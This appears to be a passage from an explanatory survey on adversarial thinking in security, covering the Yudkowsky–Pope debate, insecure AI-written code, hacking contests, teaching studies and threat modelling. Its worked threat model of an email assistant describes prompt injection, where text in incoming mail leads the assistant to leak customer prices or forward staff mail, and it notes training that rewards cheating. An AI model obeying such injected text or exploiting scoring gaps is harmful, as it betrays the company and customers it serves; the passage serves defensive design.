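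Priorities and job descriptions appear to matter as well as awareness. An earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners knew little about threats to security and privacy. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), they attributed this to practitioners prioritising functionality. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why companies leave out defences against such attacks. The title suggests one possible reason, which is that practitioners see security as outside their field.

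Most of this research predates ChatGPT. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed people at companies with fewer than 200 employees, and only two of the organisations in the Microsoft study built their models without a ready-made toolkit or service. These studies therefore provide little evidence about the companies that now train the largest language models, and many of those companies employ red teams.

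### The dispute over a security mindset for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that alignment requires a way of thinking that even most security-conscious programmers lack. He made the case in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a computer-security professional and a philanthropist.

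Yudkowsky calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". A programmer with this habit worries that someone will steal the users' password file, so she encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. If she is still worried, she can encrypt that key and hide a second one. But an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly may get every key at once, so hiding more keys adds little protection.

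Someone with what Yudkowsky calls a security mindset notices that the design assumes the attacker cannot read the disk, and tries to do without that assumption. She stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a login but nobody can turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file still has no password to type into the login page. Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly than most people, who apply it to both habits. The dialogue gives "deep security" as an alternative name.

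Yudkowsky describes people without even ordinary paranoia as "happy innocents". When asked what could go wrong, an amateur who has invented a weak cipher may reply that it is so strong that a user who loses the password will never recover the data. Yudkowsky suspects, from professional experience rather than measurements, that some people cannot take an attacker's point of view even when prompted. Oliveira and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since participants found far more vulnerabilities after a hint. But finding a flaw in a short piece of someone else's code is easier than attacking one's own invention.

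Yudkowsky argues that this advice applies to alignment even though a model in training has no human enemy. The danger, in his view, comes from optimisation, meaning any process that searches systematically for particular outcomes. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but a process that selects for unusual behaviour might. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI system to search in this way and to reach situations that its designers never imagined.

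Yudkowsky gives an example from a conversation about a system that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. The other person thought very fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the design should not depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer approved the change. This design would be safe at any speed as long as the mechanism worked. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he argues that this kind of thinking matters most for very new systems, because their developers have no established practices to look up.

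The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagreed in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He thinks that machine learning has little in common with computer security, and that intuitions from one will mislead people about the other. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Models also tend to become more robust as they grow, which is rarely true of secure systems.

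Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will study it, and soon it will block almost none. If an alignment technique produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, nothing in the training process adapts to defeat it, so it will keep working as well as before. Pope would call such a technique very close to a full solution. He adds that people are not perfectly robust either, since torture or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but nobody concludes from this that all humans have bad values.

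Pope is right that training does not plot against anyone, but it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the scoring has a gap that rewards cheating, training can still produce a model that exploits it. The real disagreement is whether this resembles an attack closely enough for security habits to help. Pope also accepts that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. Both he and Yudkowsky want developers to concentrate on never creating one, though Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder than Pope does.

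The two sides disagree less about testing finished products. Pope concedes that some users will search for inputs that make a deployed model misbehave, and gives ChatGPT as an example. His 99% refers to how often a training method produces a good model, not how often a model behaves well. A model that behaved well on 99% of inputs would still fail 10 million times a day if it were used a billion times a day, and attackers would share the inputs that made it fail. A red team therefore has good reason to think like an attacker, whichever side is right about training.

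### When AI models write the code

AI models now write much of the world's new software, so developers can pass on the old blind spot by using models that produce insecure code unless someone asks for more secure code, or by failing to notice when the code is insecure.

Measured rates of insecure AI-generated code vary widely. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarises several studies. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 tasks designed around common and dangerous weaknesses, and about 40% of its 1,689 programs were vulnerable. On BaxBench, which has models write the server side of web applications, roughly half of the correct programs were open to attack. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower figure from public code on GitHub, where 12.1% of 7,703 files that developers had attributed to AI tools contained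 a detectable weakness.

These figures measure different things. Pearce and colleagues picked tasks in which mistakes were likely, while many files on GitHub do nothing that an attacker could exploit. Coding models have also become much better at programming since the first Copilot, but not necessarily at security. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites a study in which 45% of samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones.

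A lack of knowledge does not fully explain the problem. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a comparison of several models, reports that the models can identify vulnerabilities in code they have just written. Asking for "secure code" only sometimes helped. Developers got better results by naming the exact precaution, such as hashing passwords with a random addition called a salt, but a developer has to know about a precaution to ask for it. Similarly, many human programmers stored passwords securely only when a researcher told them to.

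In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 14 developers work with AI coding assistants. None mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out. Experience made no clear difference, though 14 people are too few to rule one out. Most of the developers had said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and one warned that such code "can look correct but still be insecure".

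Larger experiments also suggest that developers trust AI-written code too easily. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* describes a study by Perry and colleagues, who found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelancers a password-storage task. Most groups had an assistant rigged to suggest MD5, an outdated method that attackers can crack quickly, but the freelancers still showed high trust in the code.

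This seems to conflict with what developers say in interviews and surveys. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), most participants said they mistrusted the assistants' suggestions, and many feared other people would accept them blindly. A survey by the software company Sonar found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but fewer than half reviewed it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-review tools, so it benefits from alarming figures. Developers' general suspicion may do little good unless something makes them apply it to the specific code they are working on.

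Lack of time is probably part of the reason. Developers use these models to work faster, and a careful security review uses up some of the time they save. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 38% of respondents to Sonar's survey said AI-written code takes longer to review than a colleague's.

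## Is attacking well a trait, a skill or a matter of experience?

A handful of researchers broke dozens of published AI model defences that other experts had tested and trusted. They may have an unusual way of thinking, or they may have had more practice. An AI company needs to know which, because it would have to hire people with a rare trait, but it could teach its own engineers a skill or give them time to practise on real systems.

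### What sets attackers apart

According to Schneier, good security professionals see the world differently. They cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it, or vote without trying to work out how to vote twice. SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He wrote that security people "just can't help it", which makes the mindset sound like a trait, though he has also wondered how much of it is innate.

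For *The security mindset: characteristics, development, and consequences* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with this description. They concluded that the mindset consists of monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating whether those flaws matter. At the car dealership, this would mean noticing that the attendant asks only for a last name, checking whether a stranger could give the same name, and deciding whether the risk of losing an insured car justifies a slower service desk. They also found that these abilities develop in different ways, so someone could presumably be good at spotting anomalies but poor at judging which ones are worth fixing.

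The interviewees mostly spoke well of their mindset, but some said it had strained their mental health, caused tension at work or harmed their relationships. Their accounts show how people who believe they have a security mindset experience it. The researchers did not interview people without one, so the study cannot show that these 21 professionals think differently from ordinary developers or find more flaws than they do.

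Some critics doubt that a single mindset exists. They argue that the security field adopted the idea with little evidence, and propose several attitudes instead, each suited to a role in developing a system. For example, someone who designs a login page might need to distrust her own assumptions, while someone who monitors it for break-ins might need the patience to read thousands of dull records. A university that accepted this view would teach the attitudes each job requires instead of trying to turn every student into a hacker. But the proposal doesn't explain how people become good at these jobs.

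Votipka and colleagues (2018) emphasised experience. They interviewed 25 people who look for vulnerabilities, either as software testers or as hackers who report the flaws they find. The two groups followed similar processes, but the researchers concluded that their results differed mainly because the hackers had broader experience and therefore knew more about security. A tester who has spent years on one company's product will have seen fewer kinds of vulnerability than a hacker who has examined fifty products.

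It is hard to separate trait, skill and experience by interviewing people who already attack well, because someone who enjoys looking for loopholes will probably spend more time doing it and end up with both the temperament and the experience. Contests in which teams attack real programs can at least measure who finds more flaws.

### Teams that build and then attack

In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) analysed three contests they held in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. The contests had three phases of about two weeks each. In the first phase, every team wrote a program to the same specification. In one contest, teams wrote software for a cash machine and its bank, which had to withstand an attacker who could intercept the messages between them.

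In the second phase, teams received the source code of every program that had passed the correctness tests and tried to find bugs in it. They had to prove each bug with a test case, which the contest software usually checked by also running it on a correct version of the program. A security bug was worth up to four times as many points as an ordinary one. Teams that found the same bug split the points, and the organisers limited how many reports a team could submit against one program. These rules rewarded teams for looking widely and for finding bugs that others missed. In the last phase, builders repaired their programs, and the repairs also showed when several reports concerned the same mistake.

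Most contestants had just completed a series of online computer security courses and had been programming for more than nine years on average. The rest were university students with less training.

Parker and colleagues used regression to estimate what predicted the number of security bugs a team found. For the 141 teams that took part in the breaking phase, the result was roughly

security bugs found = c + 1.2 × (team members) + 4.0 × (qualified builder),

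where "qualified builder" is 1 if the team's own program had passed the correctness tests and 0 if not, and c depends on the contest. A team that had qualified as a builder therefore found about four more security bugs than a team of the same size that had not. That was worth as much as three extra members. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 7.92, so the true difference could be almost nothing or nearly eight bugs.

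Parker and colleagues think that people who have built a system learn how similar systems can fail. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the experience of building. Of the 141 teams, 115 had built a program that qualified, 18 had tried but not qualified, and eight had not tried. The comparison is therefore mostly between teams that succeeded and teams that tried and failed. The successful teams may have been better programmers, as the researchers acknowledge, or may have had more free time in both phases.

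There are other reasons for caution. When the researchers analysed the overall breaking score, which included ordinary bugs, the advantage of qualified builders was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.119). They also tried every combination of candidate factors and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity, which tends to make the surviving factors look more certain than they are. The chosen model explained only 20% of the variation in how many security bugs teams found.

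Years of programming experience dropped out of that model. This agrees with the puzzle experiments, in which general experience did not help developers notice dangerous functions. More experienced teams did seem to get slightly better overall scores (p = 0.057), perhaps because programmers deal with ordinary bugs every day. Whether a team came from the online security courses also dropped out of the model. Ivory and colleagues likewise found no effect of security expertise, though in a much smaller sample. But few contest teams had not taken the courses, and those teams also differed in age and experience, so the contest result is weak evidence against security training.

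Thirty-four of the teams used automated analysis. Some used fuzzing, which feeds a program random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes, and others used software that checks code for known kinds of error. These teams had no clear advantage, which the researchers say is because such tools find generic faults such as crashes, while most security bugs in the contests came from poor design or misused cryptography, which a person had to understand to exploit. The result applies to the tools of 2015 and 2016, not to AI models that can reason about a program's design.

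Each extra team member was associated with about 1.2 more security bugs found (95% interval 0.35 to 2.04). Parker and colleagues suggest that larger teams can divide the code between them and read more of it. An extra member adds hours of work as well as another way of thinking, so this finding does not show that varied thinking helps. The count included bugs that other teams also found, and a team could raise it by using one trick on several programs, so it measured how many bugs each team found but not its coverage.

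### Seeing other people's errors

In *Understanding the How and the Why*, Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022) studied a smaller contest in more detail, following 14 teams of undergraduates who both built and attacked systems during a three-week course. Each team spent a week building a smart-home controller that let users give others their right to operate a light or read a thermometer. The teams then attacked one another's controllers while repairing their own. They had to explain in writing why they made each change and how they thought of each attack.

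At the end of the building week, the programs still contained 79 vulnerabilities. In 29 cases the team had left out a protection, in 25 it had made a programming mistake, and in 25 it had misunderstood what the program was supposed to do. Four teams, for instance, assumed that every set of instructions from a user would end with a line break. This was not in the specification, but all the instructors' sample tests happened to end that way. If an attacker left out the line break, the controller would wait forever and stop serving anyone else.

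Teams rarely discovered their own misunderstandings. They introduced 34 and corrected only nine during the building week, often prompted by a failure in one of the instructors' tests. Once the teams could attack each other, they exploited 17 of the remaining 25. One team had edited the faulty part of its code twice without noticing the problem, and fixed it only after opponents exploited it.

Many programming mistakes also survived the building week, but opponents found them more easily. They exploited 22 of the 25, nearly always by accident while testing for something else. Finding a misunderstanding usually required an attack designed to expose it. A team that believes all instructions end with a line break has no reason to try one that doesn't, just as Wason's students had no reason to try a set of numbers that broke their rule. The teams needed other people to find the kind of mistaken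 assumption that Yudkowsky warned about in MIRI's dialogue.

Teams that wrote detailed designs left out fewer protections and made fewer programming mistakes, but they tended to keep to the design even where it was wrong. One such team described at length how its program would track who had passed rights to whom, but did not consider that the chain could form a circle. A circular chain sent the program into an endless loop.

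The same students were often better at attacking other teams' programs than at testing their own. Four teams that had not tested their own programs thoroughly wrote comprehensive tests when they attacked others. A personal trait is unlikely to have changed in a few days, so the difference probably came from the task, although the teams also had more time by then and earned points for every flaw they found. At least one team learned from being attacked. After opponents exploited a mistake in how its program withdrew users' rights, the team began checking other programs for the same flaw, and credited an "enemy team" with the idea.

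This is some of the most direct evidence that experience gives people ideas for attacks, but it comes from a few teams in a small study. Fulton and colleagues studied students at one university, who knew from the start that security would count. They could observe only associations. All of these contests involved conventional software, and someone good at finding errors in access rights may not be good at persuading a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

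### What classes have achieved

Teachers have had trouble defining the attacker's mindset, and usually describe it as the ability to think like a hacker. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) objected that teachers can't set clear goals for students from this definition. They split the ability into technical capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning. A teacher can then check separately whether a student knows how a network works, can imagine a strange use for it, and can predict what an opponent will do next.

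Hamman worked mainly on strategic reasoning, which he thought courses neglected. His textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, describes a game in which one player hides something in one of a row of boxes and another looks for it. One box is the obvious choice because its label differs from the others. A player who expects the opponent to think of that box tends to choose the third one, and a player who thinks another step ahead may choose the box at the right-hand end. In the book's results, 54% of seekers and 45% of hiders chose the third box, while 11% of seekers and 22% of hiders chose the end box. Someone who knows these habits can do better than chance, and a defender might use similar reasoning to guess where an intruder will look for valuable files.

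*Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports the effect of two hours of instruction in the basics of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Afterwards, cybersecurity students were significantly better at anticipating other people's strategic actions than they had been on a test beforehand. The researchers measured answers to strategic problems, not whether students found more flaws in a system.

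The teaching slides *Adversarial Thinking Teaching Students to Think Like a Hacker* include a game theory lesson in which students work in groups on a Second World War naval battle, the judgment of Solomon, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma with hackers. The stated goal is that students will be able to analyse a strategic scenario "from a game theory perspective", which they could do without ever finding a vulnerability.

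Game theory may also leave out the hardest part of an attack. The computer scientist Fred Schneider has pointed out that a game specifies every move open to each player, while identifying the possible moves is a central challenge in security. A thief at the dealership needs to notice that he can give somebody else's name, rather than calculate the best of several known strategies. According to Hamman's textbook, people can learn strategic thinking "relatively easily". His experiment supports this for strategic problems, but it does not show that people can learn to find vulnerabilities as easily.

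Others have students practise attacks. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský and Cermak, 2018) describes courses at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic in which undergraduates designed hacking games for others to play on a simulated network. To create a game, a student has to plan a working attack and decide what clues another person would need to discover it. Over three semesters, students said the work gave them a deep understanding of the subject, and their fellow students rated the games very highly. These opinions don't show that anyone became better at finding flaws.

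Researchers need to know what students can do without a course before they credit it with teaching adversarial thinking. In *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, Young and Krishnamurthi (2021) studied an introductory computing class at Brown University that began with 122 students, about two-thirds of them in their first year. Most had little or no security education. In one assignment, students had to alter a passage so that a plagiarism detector would miss it but the meaning stayed the same. In another, they had to describe how someone could abuse the features of the class's online discussion forum.

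The students did fairly well, even when they lacked the technical knowledge to build the system they were analysing. Some did not explore as far as they could have, or failed to use relevant ideas they had met elsewhere. Brown is a highly selective university, so other beginners might do worse. The researchers graded written answers, and for many of the tasks plausible speculation was enough.

These students knew they were supposed to look for problems, like the programmers who did better once Oliveira and colleagues had given them a hint. Young and Krishnamurthi prefer to define adversarial thinking as something a person can do at one moment and not at another, which fits both results. They also want to teach it outside security courses, because they believe similar thinking could reveal how a machine learning system would harm minority groups before a company releases it.

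There may be a reason to start teaching security early. In *I Don’t Know Too Much About It*, Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed undergraduate and graduate computer science students about security and privacy. The students' attitudes matched many of those other researchers had observed in professional developers. If many students acquire these attitudes before their first job, employers' deadlines and rewards cannot be the only cause.

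Attacking well looks more like a skill people build through experience than a gift a few are born with, but the evidence does not rule out differences in talent. The teaching studies report improved test scores, good written answers and satisfied students. To learn whether a course produces better attackers, a researcher could randomly assign students to it and then give everyone the same unfamiliar programs to break. Build It, Break It, Fix It already provides a way to score the results.

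### Who gets the experience

People who want to practise on real products often use bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A beginner may spend weeks on a product without finding a flaw, or find one that somebody else has already reported. People with savings and free evenings can bear this more easily.

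The people who do this work are very similar demographically. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, surveyed 3,493 hackers on its platform and found that 94% were men, 90% were white or Asian, 3% were Latinx and 3% were African American. A few very active people submit most of the reports, so the group that shapes the results is probably even less diverse.

For *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues interviewed 16 vulnerability finders from marginalised groups in 2021 about how they had entered the field. Most had discovered it on their own and learned from scattered materials outside working hours. They considered mentors critical for learning and for meeting others, but many said mentors were hard to find without already having a job in the field. Newcomers may therefore lack a mentor's help when they are trying to gain their first experience.

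Any beginner faces some of these difficulties, but the researchers found that disadvantages such as lower pay for women made most of the difficulties worse. Interviewees also described discrimination and feeling that they did not belong. In a separate survey of 300 people by the security company Synack, members of marginalised groups were more likely to feel excluded and to believe there was a limit to how far they could rise.

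The field is unusually open in other ways. Hackers publish detailed accounts of the flaws they have found, and anyone can practise for free on deliberately vulnerable systems. People can also report flaws under a pseudonym. Many of the interviewees did this to hide their gender or another part of their identity, which may have protected them but also made it harder for newcomers like them to notice them. Interviewees said they felt more welcome when they saw a variety of people in the community.

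The 16 interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, or how much they reduce the number of skilled attackers. Fulton, Katcher and colleagues asked participants for a CV or a personal page to confirm that they worked in the field, so they did not hear from people who had given up trying to enter it.

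## How can developers be made to ask how a system could fail?

Most developers will never have a hacker's experience of breaking other people's systems, but their employers can give them procedures that make them look for failures at set points, such as when they draw up a design or submit code.

### Threat modelling step by step

To write a threat model, a team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, credit these four questions to Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling at Microsoft. Developers have the most trouble with the question of what can go wrong, because people who have designed a system for ordinary use tend to picture it being used that way.

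STRIDE is a set of prompts for asking how a system could fail. According to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, and Microsoft later used it on all its products. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as another person or program), tampering (changing data or software without permission), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable to its users) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers reserved for someone else).

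*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes how an analyst applies the technique. She first draws a diagram of the people and outside systems involved, the running programs, the data stores and the flows of data between them. She also writes down her assumptions, for example that an attacker can read messages in transit. Next she decides which of six threat categories apply to each part of the diagram. Spoofing and repudiation apply to a customer outside the system, tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to stored or moving data, and all six apply to a running program. For each match she works through a catalogue of known threats, crosses out those that her assumptions exclude, and documents the rest.

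### A threat model for an email assistant

Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives its sales staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, looks up earlier correspondence and can send replies. The diagram shows the outside senders, the mailbox, the assistant program, the language model it calls and the messages between them.

The company's main assets are its confidential mail, including the prices it has agreed with each customer, and its ability to speak in its own name. A reply sent in that name could commit the company to a discount. The sales staff also need their email to keep working.

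Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the language model. The text may be in the body of a message, the subject line, an attachment, the sender's display name or an old message quoted at the bottom. Even an email from a colleague can be unsafe, because she may have forwarded something a stranger wrote. The model receives its developer's instructions and the email together as text, and may follow a sentence in the email as if the developer had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

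Possible attackers include a fraudster who wants customers to pay invoices into a different account, a competitor who wants the price list, a dismissed employee with a grudge, and a current employee who uses the assistant to read mail he is not allowed to open. The team can go through the six categories with these people in mind.

| Category | Bad outcome | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The assistant treats an impostor as a regular supplier | A person confirms any change of bank details by phoning a number already on file | Send mail from unfamiliar addresses under familiar names and see how the assistant handles it |
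| Tampering | Text in an email changes what the assistant does | Ordinary software, not the language model, decides which actions it may take | Put harmless instructions in test emails and check whether the assistant acts on them |
| Repudiation | Nobody can tell whether an employee or the assistant promised a discount | The system logs every reply, who approved it and which messages the assistant had read | Pick some old replies and ask a colleague to reconstruct how each came about |
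| Information disclosure | A reply reveals another customer's prices | The assistant can open only the correspondence of the customer it is answering | Plant made-up prices in the mailbox and look for them in replies to other customers |
| Denial of service | The assistant and another company's automatic reply answer each other all night | The system limits replies per sender and per hour | Connect two automatic repliers in a test mailbox |
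| Elevation of privilege | An outsider uses the assistant to forward mail that only staff can read | A person approves every new recipient | Check that the system blocks forwarding even when the language model requests it |

One malicious email could fit three of these rows, but the overlap is harmless because the categories are there to prompt ideas. Most of the safeguards limit the damage the assistant can do once someone has fooled it. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences suggest that a determined attacker would get past a filter for malicious instructions if the company relied on one instead. If the company adds a filter, its tests should include attacks by someone who knows how the filter works.

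STRIDE also misses some failures that involve no attacker. If an assistant tells an honest customer the wrong delivery date, it has failed, but the error fits none of STRIDE's categories.

### Attack trees and misuse cases

The table starts from the parts of the system. An attack tree, which Schneier (1999) introduced in *Attack Trees*, starts from what an attacker wants. The goal is the root of the tree and the ways of reaching it are the branches. For the competitor, part of the tree might be

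get the price list = (log in as an employee) OR (get a message to the assistant AND have the assistant open the list AND have its reply leave the company).

The competitor needs only one side of the OR, so the company has to deal with both. But all three steps joined by AND must succeed, so blocking any one closes that route. For example, the company can stop the assistant from opening the price list, even though it can't stop strangers from sending it email. A textbook chapter also called *Attack Trees* (2014) suggests using trees either to find threats or to organise threats a team has found in other ways.

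Misuse cases build on use cases, the short accounts many teams already write of someone using the system as intended. In one use case, a customer asks when her furniture will arrive, and the assistant looks up the order and replies. In the matching misuse case, a stranger asks about her order, and the assistant tells him where and when it will be delivered. The writer then marks capture points, where the system could prevent or detect the misuse. For example, the assistant could check that the request came from the address on the account before looking up the order.

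Misuse cases suit developers who are put off by security jargon, since they only have to retell a familiar story with a different character. But they have no catalogue to consult, so they depend on what they can imagine. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which Opdahl and Sindre compared misuse cases with attack trees. The 63 students who took part seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct.

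### What threat modelling finds and misses

Scandariato and colleagues did check. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students applied STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. The 41 students in the first two years worked in ten teams. They had three lectures on the subject and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. On average, each team's members spent 25 hours in total.

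The researchers calculated two scores for each team:

precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36, so a typical list was mostly right but left out almost two-thirds of the threats it should have contained. Teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 if the time they spent writing them up is included. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with some security already built in, and scored 0.76 for precision and 0.31 for recall.

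Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. Without the best team, average recall in the first two years drops to about 0.29. Spending longer did not seem to help. Teams that rated the search as harder found more threats (a correlation of 0.81), perhaps because they understood how much there was to find. Most students did not realise how much they had missed, so a company that receives an accurate but incomplete list may think the job is finished.

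The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in Microsoft's catalogue, and nobody attacked the system to see what would work, so these scores don't measure how well the students found its real flaws. A student who thought of a new kind of attack would have earned no credit for it and might have received a lower precision score.

The same problem arises when a company uses a checklist. In a book chapter also called *Attack Trees*, Schneier mentions Californian art thieves who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. A homeowner's list of doors and windows would not have helped. Similarly, prompt injection fits under tampering, but the catalogue the students used is older than chatbots built on large language models, so an analyst who only worked through its entries would not be led to it. Schneier's complaint, though, was about people who work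 without a method and think of threats until they run out of ideas. A checklist at least takes them through the known threats.

Listing every threat to every part of a system diagram can take weeks. The students would have had 214 threats on average if they had done this, and Scandariato and colleagues estimated that one analyst would need seven working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest. The students avoided this by analysing similar parts together.

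Teams can also save time by deciding first which risks matter. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one assessing risk at the start and the other at the end. Participants who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers found no difference in productivity between the two techniques for high-priority threats, so part of the advantage may have come from working longer.

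### Threat modelling in a working organisation

Most evaluations of threat modelling use students and invented tasks. For *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of the 67 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks. Instead of STRIDE, they used a military planning method called Center of Gravity. In this method, an analyst names the organisation's objective, then the asset on which everything else depends. She lists what that asset needs in order to work, what could take each of these things away and who might do so, and then plans defences.

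Participants practised the method on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* in a one-hour class, then spent up to an hour applying it to their own jobs. This took them 37 minutes on average, and they proposed 147 measures in total. They said 33% of the measures were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already in place. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 participants said they used ideas from the method in their routine work.

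After 120 days, the researchers checked the organisation's records. Several participants had recommended a login step in addition to a password, and this had stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges. New monitoring software on 1,331 machines had detected 541 attempted intrusions. The organisation had also repaired three previously unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

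Seventeen outside researchers, not the participants, found those three vulnerabilities in a 24-hour trial. A participant had suggested paying outsiders to look for flaws. Threat modelling had led the organisation to ask for help, which is useful but doesn't show that the staff had become good at attacking systems. Most of the other measures were standard advice as well. Stevens and colleagues consider this result important because the organisation had followed official standards for years without taking these precautions.

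The study had no comparison group, so an hour's meeting about neglected precautions might have achieved as much. The participants were volunteers, and two of the organisation's own leaders judged their plans. The leaders found 24 of the 25 plans at least somewhat likely to deal with the threats, but only 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately. The staff were also defending a network, and developers may find it harder to criticise a product they designed.

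### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, the leader first describes the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

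The furniture wholesaler's team might imagine that the company has switched off the email assistant after a year. One person might write that the first 200 replies were so good that the sales staff stopped reading them before approving them. Another might write that the assistant kept agreeing to discounts because customers asked nicely. STRIDE probably wouldn't have led the team to either problem, although the first would undermine several safeguards in the team's threat model.

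Klein describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member used the premortem to say that the programs would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise gave people an excuse to say what they knew. It can't supply knowledge that no participant has, so a team that has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to list it as a possible cause of failure.

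Klein supports the technique with an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Collins, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might happen. Psychologists call imagining an event this way prospective hindsight. Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* that prospective hindsight increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The experiment does not support this much stronger claim, because the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

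Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures, and measured their confidence in the plan. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing either pros and cons or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident to begin with, and it doesn't show that they had found the plan's flaws.

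*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports two small experiments about computer security. The plan was an email, supposedly from the university's IT department, that told people to change their passwords within five days or lose access to the network. Among 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The email closely resembles those criminals send to steal passwords, but here again, confidence ratings cannot show whether anybody noticed. In the second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly.

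Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring whether a premortem finds real flaws. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams that used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Senior academics scored the risks without knowing which technique had produced them. Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and more of the problems that had occurred. This is the best evidence for the technique, though it comes from a single hardware scenario.

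Practitioners are also enthusiastic about premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the technique, but the reviewers were assessing their own industry's practice.

A team may also find problems without changing its plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. Each team thought of an average of 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, a list of reasons for failure can leak, and the exercise can delay a plan or weaken it.

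### Reminders during coding

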